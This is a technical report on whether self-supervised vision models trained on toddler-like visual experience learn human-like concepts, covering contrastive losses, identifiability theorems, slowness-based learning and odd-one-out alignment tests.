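# Human-like visual experience and whether AI models learn human concepts from it

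## The question and the ideas needed to ask it

Self-supervised learning trains a model on unlabelled data, using a task made from the data itself. With images, the model often learns to match two different pictures of the same thing. A toddler gets such pictures naturally when she turns a cup in her hands. The handle goes out of sight and comes back, her fingers cover part of the rim, and the light moves across the side. A computer model usually gets them from software that cuts two random rectangles out of one web photograph of a cup and shifts the colours of each.

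Neither learner needs to hear the word "cup" to do this. But they see different pictures, so they may learn different things. Researchers in machine learning and developmental psychology therefore ask whether a model would learn to group things as people do if it were trained on the kind of images people see, and whether a model trained on altered photographs misses something.

Here, a view is one image of a thing or scene, either as a learner receives it at one moment or as software makes it by altering another image. A view scheme is the rule that decides which views count as showing the same thing. The software counts two views as matching if they came from the same photograph. *When Does Contrastive Visual Representation Learning Work?* (2021) gives typical settings for making these views. The cropped rectangle covers anywhere from 8% to 100% of the photograph, so a view of a cup may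 show only a patch of glaze. Half the views are mirror images, and brightness, contrast, saturation and hue all change at random. A plausible rule for the toddler is continuity, meaning that whatever she sees from one second to the next is one thing while it stays in her hands. Researchers can't observe that rule in her brain, so a researcher who trains a model on a child's views has to choose it.

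### How a model learns from two views

The model turns each view into a representation, a list of numbers that other programs can then use to compare and classify images. *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations* (Chen, Kornblith and colleagues, 2020) made the crop-and-recolour recipe standard, and its system uses a list of 2,048 numbers. Training moves the representations of two views of the same photograph, called a positive pair, closer together and moves them away from the representations of views of other photographs, called negatives.

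A single number, the loss, measures how badly the model is doing, and training drives it down. The usual one here is InfoNCE, which van den Oord, Li and Vinyals (2018), in *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding*, introduced. In the two-view form that *When Softmax Fails at the Top* (2026) uses, it is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}[\log p], \quad\text{where}\quad p = \frac{e^{s(u,v_0)/\tau}}{e^{s(u,v_0)/\tau} + e^{s(u,v_1)/\tau} + \dots + e^{s(u,v_K)/\tau}}$$

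Here $u$ represents one view of the cup, $v_0$ represents its partner, and $v_1$ to $v_K$ represent $K$ views of other things. The function $s$ is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The temperature $\tau$ is a positive constant that the researcher sets. Lowering it makes small differences in similarity matter more. The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ means an average over many such pairs.

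To compute the loss, we score how similar one view of the cup is to each picture in a line-up, convert the scores into shares that add up to one, and take the negative logarithm of the true partner's share, $p$. If the line-up holds the partner and one negative, with similarities of 0.9 and 0.1 and a temperature of 0.5, the partner gets 83% of the total and the loss is about 0.18. A model that could not tell the two apart would give each half, for a loss of about 0.69. Real line-ups are much longer. With a batch of 8,192 photographs, Chen and colleagues set each positive pair against 16,382 negatives.

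To win this game, a model needs whatever the two partners have in common. A latent variable is an unobserved factor that helps produce an image, such as which object is present, the camera angle, or the lighting. Van den Oord and colleagues describe their method as extracting the latent variables that the inputs share. To show how much a model can discard, they note that an image may contain thousands of bits of information, while a label that picks one of 1,024 categories contains ten. If a latent variable differs at random between partners, it doesn't help match them, and the model can drop it. The representation then has an invariance, meaning that it stays the same when that variable changes.

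Chen and colleagues found that cropping alone taught their model rather little, and they suspected a shortcut. Most crops of one photograph have similar colours, so a network can match them by colour and ignore shape. Recolouring each crop separately prevents this. They tested the result with a linear probe, a simple classifier that learns from labels while the model's representation stays frozen. As they raised the strength of the recolouring from one-eighth to full, the probe's accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, rose from 59.6% to 63.2%. The same change slightly hurt a model that learned from labels throughout, so the gain came from removing the colour shortcut from the matching task.

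The drawback is that training also pushes the model to discard colour information. Chen and colleagues measured this kind of effect most clearly with rotation. They added random quarter-turns to the views, trained the model, and tested whether a small network could tell which turn an image had undergone. Using the final output, where the loss applies, the network was right 25.6% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Using the layer before that, which is the one researchers keep, it was right 67.6% of the time. So a view scheme pushes a model towards an invariance but doesn't always remove the information from every layer.

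No crop of a photograph shows the far side of the cup, so the software's scheme never directly teaches that front and back belong together. The toddler's scheme teaches this every few seconds. But the toddler never sees a red cup turn green in her hands, while the software is constantly shown changes like that. We would expect the two schemes to keep and discard different information, and theorists have proved versions of this under idealised assumptions.

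Neither set of omissions is right in general. Tian, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *What Makes for Good Views for Contrastive Learning?*, illustrate this with Funes, a Borges character whose memory is so exact that it bothers him when a dog seen from the side and the same dog seen from the front a minute later share a name. Funes has too little invariance, while a model trained to ignore the light would have too much if it had to tell the time of day from photographs. Tian and colleagues conclude that the best views depend on the task. The task here is unusual because the model has to end up with the concepts that people have.

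### What counts as sharing a concept

A model can correctly name every photograph of a cup and still represent cups quite differently from the way people do. It might group cups with bowls and teapots, or with light bulbs and golf balls because all of these are small, pale and round. Its accuracy at naming cups may not distinguish between these cases. In this report, sharing a concept therefore means grouping and separating things as people do, which is more demanding than naming them correctly. Agreement with human concepts is the degree to which a model does this, as distinct from its accuracy on any one task.

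Child development gives a reason to look past names. In *Natural Latents*, a mathematical paper on when one mind's concepts translate into another's, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) point out that babies can learn a new word from a handful of examples. That is far too few to single out one meaning from all the conceivable ones, so babies must do nearly all of the narrowing before they hear the word. One way they could do this is by looking at things.

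Psychologists use the odd-one-out task to test how people group things. A person sees three pictures, say a cup, a teapot and a light bulb, and picks the one that fits least. The largest set of such answers comes from a project called THINGS. *Human-like Cognitive Generalization for Large Models via Brain-in-the-loop Supervision* (2025) puts it at 4.7 million judgments from 12,340 people, covering pictures of 1,854 kinds of object. Researchers can give a model the same test by comparing its representations of the three pictures, finding the most similar pair and counting the remaining picture as the model's answer. The score is the share of answers that match people's, and random guessing would get a third.

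Models can differ considerably in which pictures they represent as similar. *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation* (2025) took a range of networks and correlated one network's distances between the THINGS pictures with another's. The correlations were typically between 0.2 and 0.5.

"As people do" is somewhat ambiguous. The psychologist Amos Tversky argued in 1977 that human judgments of similarity depend on context and can be asymmetric, so that people judge A to be more like B than B is like A. This makes it hard to treat similarity as distance on a map. *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment* (2026) pairs this argument with Robert Nosofsky's 1986 result that a map can fit human judgments very well if its dimensions are stretched differently for each context. For example, a cup goes with a teapot in a kitchen, but perhaps with a bucket in a leaking boat.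 A model can therefore agree with people in one context and not in another, and a single score averages over that difference.

### Three claims about human-like views

People who say that human-like views are important for human-like concepts may mean any of three things, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for another.

- Human-like views are sufficient: a model that learns from them will end up grouping things as people do.
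- Human-like views are necessary: a model that learns without them will not.
- Human-like views help: a model gets closer to people's groupings, or gets there with less data, than it would with other views.

The sufficiency claim is the hardest to state precisely, because it depends on the learner as well as the views. If a model is trained on what a child saw and fails to learn what the child learned, the views may have lacked something. But the child may also have had an innate prior, or structure present before any visual experience, that the model lacked. A sufficiency claim therefore has to specify the kind of learner.

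The claim that human-like visual experience is necessary is easier to refute, because one model that learned only from altered web photographs and grouped things just as people do would be enough. Even that result would call for some care, since people took those photographs, usually of things they cared about and from angles they found natural, so the photographs still reflect a little of how people look at the world.

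The claim that human-like views help is the weakest, and the only one that a single well-run comparison can support directly. The comparison needs two copies of the same model, trained on equal amounts of data that differ only in their views. Footage from a child's head camera and a collection of web photographs also differ in what they show, how sharp they are and how often they show the same room. If a model trained on one does better than a model trained on the other, any of these differences could be the cause.

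### The natural abstractions hypothesis

The natural abstractions hypothesis, a well-known idea in AI alignment, implies that views should matter less than all this suggests. John Wentworth set it out in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2021). It holds that many different kinds of learner settle on roughly the same high-level concepts because the concepts come from the world. Most of the detail in a physical system has no effect on anything far away. The information that does have an effect fits in a short summary, and according to the hypothesis, those summaries are the concepts people use, such as trees and cars. Wentworth presents this as an empirical claim that still needs testing.

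Wentworth's favourite illustration, repeated in *The Plan* (2025), is a gas in a box. Collisions between molecules quickly make any knowledge of where each one is useless. Soon anyone, whether a human, an alien or a superintelligence, can predict what the gas will do only from its energy, volume and number of molecules.

The theorem in Natural Latents shows where view schemes challenge this. Take two learners, Alice and Bob, and two observations, such as two views of a cup. A latent variable in Alice's model of the world is "natural" if it meets two conditions. Under mediation, once Alice knows the variable, one view gives her no further information about the other. Under redundancy, she can work out the variable from either view alone. Wentworth and Lorell prove that if Alice's variable meets both conditions, it is a function of any variable Bob uses that satisfies mediation, so someone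 who knew Bob's variable could in principle work out hers. They also prove that no weaker condition on Alice's variable gives this guarantee, and that approximate versions of the conditions give an approximate guarantee.

The theorem assumes that Alice and Bob make the same predictions about the two observations and agree on how to divide the world into them. A view scheme interferes with exactly that. Wentworth and Lorell's own example of redundancy is the colour of a bicycle, which one can recover from any small patch of the picture. This is the same fact that Chen and colleagues regarded as a shortcut and got rid of. The colour of the cup is redundant across the toddler's views, and after recolouring it is no longer redundant across the software's. The two learners live in one world, but the theorem promises nothing about whether their concepts will translate. (It doesn't show that they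 will differ, either.)

*Natural Abstractions* (Chan, Lang and Jenner, 2023), a review of Wentworth's programme, raises the general form of this worry. If two particles are always on the same side of a line, each one's position carries information about the other's. But if we describe the same particles by their midpoint and the distance between them, those two quantities may share no information. Physicists use both descriptions, and the theory does not determine which is right.

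A defender of the hypothesis could reply that limited views might leave a model with fewer concepts than people have, without giving it strange ones. Someone who has never seen snow has no concept of it, but will pick it up from a few examples after the first snowfall. This reply seems plausible for cups, and less so for a scheme that actively trains a property away. Theory can't settle the matter yet. Chan, Lang and Jenner found no theorem implying that different learners converge. Wentworth and Lorell see signs of convergence in practice, including among separately trained networks, but *The Plan* still describes it as wide open how networks come to represent the world's structure. If the hypothesis holds in a strong form, the necessity claim is false, at least for everyday concepts, and a model with enough varied experience should arrive at "cup" by almost any route.

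### Shared concepts and shared goals

Part of the interest in this question comes from AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what people want. But an AI system could share people's concepts without sharing their goals. For example, a robot could group cups exactly as people do and still aim to smash them all.

*Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and Ho, 2023) argues that what a person values depends on the concepts they use to understand a situation. It studies inverse reinforcement learning, in which a system infers someone's goals from their actions, and shows that a system that neglects the person's concepts can get the goals systematically wrong. *Concept Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2024) goes further and argues that matching concepts has to come before any attempt to match values.

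People disagree about how much shared concepts would help AI systems and humans share goals. Chan, Lang and Jenner describe an especially fortunate world in which human values are among the concepts that most AI systems learn, and alignment is mainly a matter of pointing a system at them. Even if human values were not among the shared concepts, sharing others would make it easier to interpret what happens inside a model. One reader of *The Plan* objected that concepts such as love and humour may depend on the particular make-up of a human mind, in which case they would not be natural concepts for an AI, however well it understood gases and trees. If so, human-like visual experience is least likely to supply the concepts that bear most directly on human values.

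## Predicting what a set of views will teach

It would be useful to know roughly what a model will learn from a month of head-camera footage before training it. We can predict this on paper in three steps.

1. List the latent variables behind the images. For a cup on a table, these might be which object it is, the angle we see it from, the lighting and the background.
2. For each variable, ask how much it changes between the two views in a positive pair.
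3. Predict that the model will keep the variables that stay the same and discard the ones that change.

For the crop-and-recolour software, this predicts that a model will keep the object's identity and the camera angle and discard hue. The third step is the doubtful one, because a model might keep something that changes across the views or fail to learn something that stays the same. The assumptions behind the theorists' proofs give a fair idea of when to trust that step.

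### A theorem about content and style

*Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style* (von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues, 2021) divides the latent variables into a content block, $c$, which is identical in both views of every positive pair, and a style block, $s$, which may differ. An unknown function $f$ turns the two blocks into an image, so one view is $x = f(c, s)$ and its partner is $\tilde{x} = f(c, \tilde{s})$.

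The learner is a function $g$ that turns an image into as many numbers as there are content variables, each between 0 and 1. Training minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\lVert g(x) - g(\tilde{x})\rVert^2\big] - H(g(x))$$

The first term is the average squared distance between the representations of two partners. The second, $H$, is entropy, which measures how widely the representations spread out. Without this term, a model could do perfectly by giving every image the same representation. InfoNCE approximates this objective when the number of negatives is very large.

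The theorem is that any smooth $g$ that reaches the minimum has the form $g(x) = h(c)$, where $h$ is invertible. So the representation depends only on the content, and someone who knew $h$ could recover the content from it. A function of content alone can bring the distance to zero and still spread its outputs evenly over the whole range, which gives the most entropy possible. Every $g$ that reaches the minimum must therefore do both. If $g$ depended on style, some partners would get different representations, and the distance would be above zero. A separate step shows that a $g$ with evenly spread outputs can't give different contents the same representation.

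The proof needs several assumptions, and most of them do not fully hold for real images. The image has to determine every latent variable, which fails for a cup whose handle is out of sight. The latent variables have to be continuous, which object categories are not. Every style variable must have some chance of changing, and those that change must be able to take any nearby value, but image software often changes several together in a fixed way. Finally, training must find the best possible solution with unlimited data.

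Von Kügelgen and colleagues first tested the theorem on simulated data that met its assumptions. They could predict content from the representation with an $R^2$ of at least 0.98, where 1 means perfect prediction. For style, the $R^2$ was 0.07 in the simplest setting but 0.80 when content influenced style, presumably because content then predicts much of the style. A variable that the representation should discard according to the theory can therefore still be predicted from it if that variable is correlated with one that the representation keeps.

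They then rendered pictures of seven kinds of object, including a teapot, a hare and a dragon, under a coloured spotlight against a coloured background. They trained a model on altered versions of these pictures and tested what they could read from its representation. The table below shows some of their scores. Guessing among the seven classes would score about 0.14 in the first column.

| How the software made the views | Object class | Background hue | Spotlight position |
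|---|---|---|---|
| Colour distortion only | 0.42 | 0.01 | 0.17 |
| Small crops only | 0.14 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Small crops and colour distortion | 1.00 | 0.02 | 0.93 |

The object's class never changes within a pair under any of these schemes, so the theorem implies that the model should always keep it. With small crops alone, the model did not. It could match partners by background colour, and apparently it learned little else. Chen and colleagues suspected the same shortcut in web photographs. When von Kügelgen and colleagues made the second view by changing hue, position or rotation inside the renderer, instead of editing the finished picture, the class score was 1.00 every time. They think software edits introduce extra factors absent from the renderer, and that a model can match on these instead of class. So the third step of the procedure needs an amendment, because a model may fail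 to keep a variable that stays the same within a pair if another such variable is easier to learn.

The last column shows why the first step also needs care. Recolouring changes the light's apparent colour but not its direction, and the direction survived. Someone who listed "lighting" as a single variable might predict that recolouring would remove it.

"Content" is a slightly misleading word, since it means whatever the view scheme leaves unchanged. If a toddler sits at one kitchen table for an hour, the kitchen wall is content. The size of the representation also matters. In the simulations, a model with too few dimensions learned a mixture of the content variables, and a model with too many used the spare dimensions to encode style, because that raised the entropy.

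A further problem is that the theorem holds only up to an invertible map, so two models can satisfy it while representing the same information differently. *Variance Fingerprints* (Smith, 2026) gives the example of two models that watch a small shape move around a screen. One represents the shape's horizontal and vertical position, and the other represents the sum and difference of the two. The problem is worse for our question than this example suggests, because tests such as odd-one-out depend on distances, and an invertible map can change distances almost arbitrarily. It could put cups closer to light bulbs than to teapots without losing any information. The theorem therefore predicts what a model can tell apart, but not how it will group things.

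Smith's remedy is to design the views so that mixtures can be detected. Suppose the software jitters the horizontal position with variance $e^{s}$ and the vertical position with variance $e^{2s}$, choosing and recording a strength $s$ for each source image. The ratio of the two variances then differs from image to image, and if a model represents sums and differences of the positions, its two numbers will be correlated within most images. Smith proves that for Gaussian variables, this is enough to recover each position separately. Engineers can record $s$ when they generate the views, but no such record exists for natural movements like the wobble of a toddler's cup.

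### Learning from what changes slowly

In video, nearly everything changes a little from one second to the next, so content and style don't divide cleanly, and a strict reading of the theorem might leave the content block empty. The theory of learning from video, which is older than the theory of learning from crops, instead ranks variables by how slowly they change.

In *Learning Invariance from Transformation Sequences*, Földiák (1991) trained a small network on patterns that moved across its input, as the image of a line moves across the retina. Each unit kept a trace, or fading average, of its recent activity, and strengthened its connections to whatever inputs were active while the trace lasted. A unit that responded to a line in one place therefore learned to respond to it in the next place too. The network became invariant to position without labels identifying the successive patterns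 as the same line. Wiskott (2003) credits an earlier description of this general idea to Geoffrey Hinton in 1989.

In *Slow feature analysis*, Wiskott and Sejnowski (2002) turned the idea into an optimisation problem. Their method looks for functions of the input that vary as slowly as possible over time. The functions must also have a fixed variance and be uncorrelated with each other, which rules out constants and copies. They found that the same unstructured network could learn to ignore position, size, rotation, contrast or, less successfully, lighting, depending only on the training sequence. This is very direct evidence that views determine what a learner ignores. However, the objects were one-dimensional patterns, and performance fell when the network had to learn several invariances at once, as a toddler must when turning a cup while walking past a window.

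Slowness alone doesn't separate one latent variable from another, and later work looked for conditions that do. In *Nonlinear ICA of Temporally Dependent Stationary Sources*, Hyvarinen and Morioka (2017) train a network to tell a short stretch of a signal from the same signal with its time points shuffled. They prove that this recovers the individual sources from a smooth nonlinear mixture if each source depends strongly enough on its own past and the dependence is unlike that of a Gaussian process. With Gaussian sources, the network undoes only the nonlinear part of the mixing, and the sources remain linearly mixed.

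Researchers can measure whether real video meets a condition like this. In *Towards Nonlinear Disentanglement in Natural Data with Temporal Sparse Coding*, Klindt, Schott and colleagues (2020) tracked the outlines of objects in YouTube and driving videos through more than 300,000 transitions between frames. Most changes in position and size were tiny and a few were large, a pattern statisticians call sparse. Sparse changes make the latent variables easier to separate. If objects usually move either sideways or up and down, a plot of their movements consists mainly of horizontal and vertical lines, whereas a model that had mixed the two directions would produce diagonals. Klindt and colleagues prove that a model recovers every latent variable, though not the variables' order or signs, if it assumes the right degree of sparseness and reproduces the distribution of image pairs exactly. The proof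 also assumes that the variables change independently. Their measurements are evidence against this assumption, because an object's motion typically changes both its position and its apparent size.

In *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?*, Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero (2026) make the opposite assumption about how the world changes. They study a method that pulls partners together while keeping the whole set of representations in a round Gaussian cloud. If the latent variables are Gaussian and all drift at the same rate, the best solution recovers them up to a rotation. They also prove that no other distribution gives this guarantee among worlds whose variables change independently and with additive noise. They checked the proofs in Lean, a program for verifying mathematics. A rotation preserves distances, so we can infer more about grouping from this result than from the content theorem.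 *DSReg* (2026) addresses the remaining rotation by adding a way to recover each variable individually.

Real footage can't satisfy all of these assumptions, because the 2020 proof requires changes that are sparser than Gaussian and the 2026 proof requires Gaussian changes. In general, the guarantee probably comes from a match between the learner's assumptions and how the world moves. *Understanding Self-Supervised Learning via Latent Distribution Matching* (2026) makes this explicit for predictive models by tracing the guarantee to the form the learner assumes for its prediction errors.

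### An example with invented numbers

If nothing stays exactly the same across views, the procedure has to measure how stable each variable is. The natural measure is the correlation between a variable's value in one view and its value in the partner view. Canonical correlation analysis finds the combinations of two sets of measurements that correlate most strongly. Harold Hotelling introduced it in 1936, using schoolchildren's reading and arithmetic scores as one of his examples. Karakasis and Saad (2026), in *From Common Information to Canonical Correlation Analysis and Beyond*, connect this method to self-supervised learning. Luthra, Bryant and colleagues (2026), in *Which Tasks Survive Self-Supervised Learning?*, prove the connection for an idealised learner, showing that an encoder with $r$ outputs keeps the $r$ features that are most stable across views.

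Take four independent latent variables $z_1, \dots, z_4$, each with a variance of 1, and let $\rho_i$ be the correlation of $z_i$ with itself across the two views. A linear encoder's output is a weighted sum $u = \sum_i w_i z_i$, and we scale the weights so that $\sum_i w_i^2 = 1$. The correlation between the outputs for the two views is then

$$\operatorname{corr}(u, \tilde{u}) = \sum_i w_i^2 \rho_i$$

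This is a weighted average of the four correlations, so it is highest when all the weight is on the variable with the largest correlation. The best second output, uncorrelated with the first, is the variable with the next largest correlation, so a two-output encoder keeps these two variables.

The correlations below are invented. The first column is for whole frames from a head camera, taken one second apart. The room hardly changes in that time, but the object of attention sometimes does. The second column is for crops that follow one object as a child moves it around, and the third is for the same crops with colour jitter added.

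| Latent variable | Whole frames | Crops on one object | Crops with colour jitter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | 0.90 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Lighting | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.20 |
| Background | 0.98 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Viewpoint | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| **Two outputs keep** | Background, lighting | Identity, lighting | Identity, background |

The encoder trained on whole frames learns which room the footage shows and whether the light is on, but nothing about cups. Cropping the same footage around the object is enough for the encoder to learn the object's identity. This is the reason for training on crops that follow a person's gaze.

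Adding jitter to the crops removes lighting, but identity was already represented, so the freed output goes to the background, even though its correlation is only 0.50. Jitter would help more with whole frames, where lowering lighting to 0.20 would leave background and identity as the top two. In this example, either cropping or jitter is enough to get identity into the representation, and combining them doesn't help identity further.

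Waiting longer between frames would not help in the same way. If each variable drifts at a steady rate, a longer wait lowers all the correlations but keeps their order. After ten seconds, each correlation is $\rho^{10}$, about 0.82 for the background, 0.60 for lighting and 0.35 for identity.

A third output would be enough to let identity into a linear whole-frame encoder. Real models have thousands of outputs, but they are nonlinear and can use them for functions of what they already encode. Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero use the fact that for Gaussian variables that drift steadily, the part of a function with degree $d$ correlates across views at $\rho^d$. The squared background therefore correlates at $0.98^2 \approx 0.96$, above lighting at 0.95, and the product of background and lighting correlates at 0.93. Counting all such powers and products, nine functions of the background and lighting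 correlate more strongly than identity, at 0.90, so identity would not appear until the tenth output. The linear prediction holds only for a learner that can't encode these functions or is discouraged from doing so. LeJEPA discourages them by training its outputs to form a Gaussian cloud, which a number and its square don't form together.

Flexible encoders also make high correlations harder to interpret. Karakasis and Saad warn that a rich enough set of possible transformations can make two views agree even when they have nothing real in common. A model's outputs may therefore match closely across views of a cup even if the model has learned nothing about the cup.

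Luthra and colleagues tested their version on CelebA, a collection of face photographs with labels for 40 attributes. They expect, for example, that a model trained on recoloured faces might still represent whether someone is smiling but lose the colour of their hair. They found the most stable directions in each model's representation without using any labels, then calculated how much of each attribute those directions should capture. For models trained on ImageNet, the typical difference between the calculated and measured amounts was below 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. A moderate number of directions recovered some attributes almost fully and others much less. This is good support for ranking by stability, but the directions came from models that had already finished training, and predicting them from the footage alone is harder.

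### What common sources of views change

We rarely have the correlations for real footage, but we can usually tell which variables change and which don't. The entries below describe typical cases for pairs about a second apart.

| Source of views | Changes within a pair | Mostly stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Random crops | Position in the frame, apparent size, which part is visible | Camera angle, lighting, colours |
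| Colour jitter | Brightness, contrast, saturation, hue | Shape, position, camera angle, direction of the light |
| Eye movements | Position on the retina, what falls on the sharp centre of vision | Lighting, the room, the angle on each object |
| Self-motion, such as walking | Viewpoint, apparent size, what hides what | Which objects are present, their colours, the layout of the room |
| Object handling | The object's angle and distance, its shading, which parts the fingers cover | The object's identity and colours, the hands, often the room behind |

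Eye movements are the natural scheme closest to random cropping, since both move the frame around a fixed scene. But people look at walls much less than at cups, while a random crop is about as likely to land on either. The next fixation (a pause of the eyes on one point) may also be on a different object, so a rule that pairs successive fixations could teach the model that a cup and the spoon beside it are alike. That might help the model learn what belongs in a kitchen, but it wouldn't help it tell cups from spoons.

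Handling an object shows many sides of it quickly while its identity stays fixed, so of the sets of views listed in the table, it should in theory be the best for learning object identity. But the child's own hands are in nearly every view, and so is the tabletop if she is sitting still. A model trained on whole frames of handling might therefore become very good at recognizing hands.

A model trained only on the three natural sources should also keep colour. That seems closer to how people see, since we tell lemons from limes partly by colour.

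### From the prediction to human concepts

Each of these proofs concerns a learner that minimises a particular loss, and nobody has shown that the brain minimises any of these losses. Experiments that swapped one object for another during a monkey's eye movements suggest that visual cortex links images seen in succession. This fits the slowness principle, but many learning rules would also link such images, and the proofs cover only a few of those rules.

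Some evidence also suggests that discarding is the wrong thing to predict. *Factorized visual representations in the primate visual system and deep neural networks* (Lindsey and Issa, 2024) distinguishes invariance from factorization. Suppose a group of neurons responds to a cup. If the responses don't change when the cup turns, they are invariant to angle, so they lack the information needed to pick the cup up by its handle. If the responses do change, but in directions unrelated to identity, then identity and angle are factorized, and another part of the brain can read either one without interference from the other.

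To measure factorization, Lindsey and Issa vary one property of a scene, such as the lighting, and calculate what share of the resulting variation lies outside the directions associated with the other properties. In recordings from macaques, both factorization and invariance were higher in the inferior temporal cortex than in V4, an earlier visual area. Lindsey and Issa then rotated the recorded data on a computer so that the directions separating the objects overlapped with the directions of other variation. The rotation left invariance unchanged but made it much harder to decode which object the monkey was seeing.

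They also compared a large set of artificial networks with twelve datasets of brain activity and behaviour from monkeys and humans. Networks that more strongly factorized lighting, background, object pose and camera viewpoint tended to match the data better. Invariance to lighting and background also went with a better match, but invariance to pose and viewpoint did not.

These are correlations across existing networks, so they don't show that factorizing a network's representation would make it more like a brain. The behavioural data show which objects people and monkeys confuse, which is related to, but not the same as, how people group things. Lindsey and Issa simulated a change of camera viewpoint by cropping the image, which never shows the side of an object. Pose is the better test because they rotated the objects by up to 90 degrees in each direction. They found a similar pattern when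 they took the variation from natural films of moving objects and moving observers.

If they are right, handled objects could teach a model too much invariance. A loss that pulls every view of a turning cup to the same point trains the model to discard the cup's angle, which the networks that best match people and monkeys seem to keep. In practice, some of this information may survive. When Chen and colleagues trained a model to ignore quarter-turns, the layer that researchers keep after training still held much of the information about rotation. Luthra and colleagues also prove that when an idealised two-view learner recovers several nearly independent attributes well, it represents them in nearly perpendicular directions, close to what Lindsey and Issa mean by factorized. Two-view learning can therefore arrange the information it keeps in a brain-like way, but it keeps the cup's angle only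 if the angle is stable enough across the views.

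## Measuring whether a model's concepts match people's

Theory can suggest what information a model will keep, but we need a test to find out whether the model groups things as people do. Researchers have several such tests, which sometimes give different results. *A Better Metric Will Not Save You* (2026) points out that the standard measures of similarity between representations give different answers on the same data, and that no independent evidence shows which is right. The choice of what to compare can also determine the conclusion. For example, if the test pictures were all either animals or vehicles, most trained models would probably seem to group them much as people do.

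A researcher who trains one model on a toddler's views and another on altered web photographs, then chooses a test, could probably find one that favours the toddler-trained model. It is safer to choose the test pictures, the network layer and the measure before training starts.

Recognition accuracy, which most researchers already report, is a poor measure of whether a model's concepts match people's. A model can name dogs correctly even if it represents them as more similar to sofas than to wolves. In *Human Alignment of Neural Network Representations*, Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues (2022) found almost no correlation (0.099) between a network's accuracy on ImageNet and its agreement with people's odd-one-out choices.

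### Odd-one-out choices

Take photographs of a dog, a wolf and a sofa, and suppose that a model's representations of them have these cosine similarities:

| Pair | Similarity | Odd one out if this pair is closest |
|---|---|---|
| Dog and sofa | 0.85 | Wolf |
| Dog and wolf | 0.80 | Sofa |
| Wolf and sofa | 0.30 | Dog |

The model represents the dog and the sofa as the closest pair, so it picks the wolf as the odd one out, whereas people pick the sofa. Training on whole frames of home video might cause this, because dogs often lie on sofas in those frames and wolves never appear.

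The model gets no credit for this triplet, although it came close. If the similarity between dog and sofa were 0.06 lower, the model would reject the sofa, as people do. Researchers can record near misses by converting the similarities into probabilities with a formula like the one in the InfoNCE loss. At a temperature of 0.1, this model would reject the wolf 62% of the time, the sofa 38% and the dog less than 1%.

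The usual score, the share of matching answers, is one third for guessing, but even a perfect model would fall well short of 100%, because people disagree with each other. Most people would reject the candelabra from a set with a cat and a dog, but it is much less clear what to reject from a knife, a table and a candelabra. The researchers behind THINGS collected 25 answers to each of 1,000 triplets and estimated a ceiling of about 67.2%. A score of 50% is therefore better than it sounds, since it covers about half the distance from guessing to the ceiling:

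$$\frac{0.500 - 0.333}{0.672 - 0.333} \approx 0.49$$

This test has two limitations for comparing views. It uses only one photograph of each kind of object, so it can't show whether a model groups the front and back of a cup together. The photographs also show a single object in plain sight, which head cameras rarely record, so a model trained on head-camera video might do badly partly because the pictures look unfamiliar.

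The standard test also gives each pair of pictures the same similarity in every context. *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment* (2026) measures the effect of context. It uses data in which people saw a picture surrounded by eight others and chose the two most similar to it. The researchers rearranged these choices into triplets, with the central picture as context. One triplet had a dog, a canoe and a horse pulling a cart. With a deer in the centre, people rejected the canoe, while a model that ignored the deer rejected the dog.

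DINOv2, a large self-supervised model, agreed with people on 53.6% of these triplets. Fitting a fixed transformation to about a million human trials raised this to 59.0%, and letting the central picture change the similarities raised it to 65.7%. So context accounts for a good deal of how people group things. But the researchers had to add the sensitivity to context afterwards, so the higher score is little evidence of what DINOv2 learned from its training. Using the rearranged triplets also means assuming that the two pictures a person chose are more similar to each other than to the rest, which participants were not asked to judge.

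### What went with agreement in existing networks

Muttenthaler and colleagues scored a wide range of existing networks on 1.46 million THINGS answers, using the cosine rule above. When they compared networks that differed in one main respect, scores varied substantially with the training objective, but little with the network's design and not visibly with the number of parameters. Training on captioned images, or on larger and more varied collections than ImageNet, was associated with better agreement. They found similar patterns in two smaller datasets, in which people had placed similar pictures close together on a screen.

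For self-supervised models, agreement with people depended on the loss as well as the views. Chen and colleagues' method, which pushes negative pairs apart, agreed with people more than did three methods that use only positive pairs, even though those three scored higher on ImageNet. A fair comparison of two view schemes therefore uses the same loss for both.

They also found that more human-like data does not necessarily help. Networks trained on Ecoset, a collection of photographs whose makers chose its categories to reflect what matters to people, agreed with people less than networks trained on ImageNet did. But Ecoset changes what the photographs show, so this result leaves open what would happen if the views themselves were more like a person's.

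Agreement also varied by concept. Networks represented food and animals fairly well, but sports equipment and royal objects poorly. An average over all triplets doesn't show this variation, which might be even greater in a model trained on visual experience from one family's home.

### How a fitted mapping hides differences

Researchers often fit a linear transformation of a model's representations to human answers, then score the model on objects left out of the fit. The score then reflects what information the model has, even if the model weights that information differently from people. Suppose our model put the dog near the sofa because both are usually indoors. A fitted transformation could shrink the "indoors" direction until the dog was closer to the wolf. The model would then pick the sofa as the odd one out, and the score would no longer reflect the mistake it had learned from its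 views.

After fitting, all the captioned-image models that Muttenthaler and colleagues tested scored between 60% and 61.5%, although their training sets ranged from 400 million to 6.6 billion images. A network trained on a very large labelled collection scored in the same range. These scores are high, but too close together to distinguish the models easily.

*Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation* (2025) tested whether the network that best predicts a set of answers is the one that generated them. It fitted 20 networks to the THINGS answers, then used one network at a time to generate artificial answers, about as inconsistent as real people's, and fitted all 20 to those from scratch. With 100,000 triplets, the network that generated the answers predicted them best less than half the time, and even with 4.2 million it did so less than 80% of the time. Stricter mappings made the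 right network easier to identify but predicted people's answers less well.

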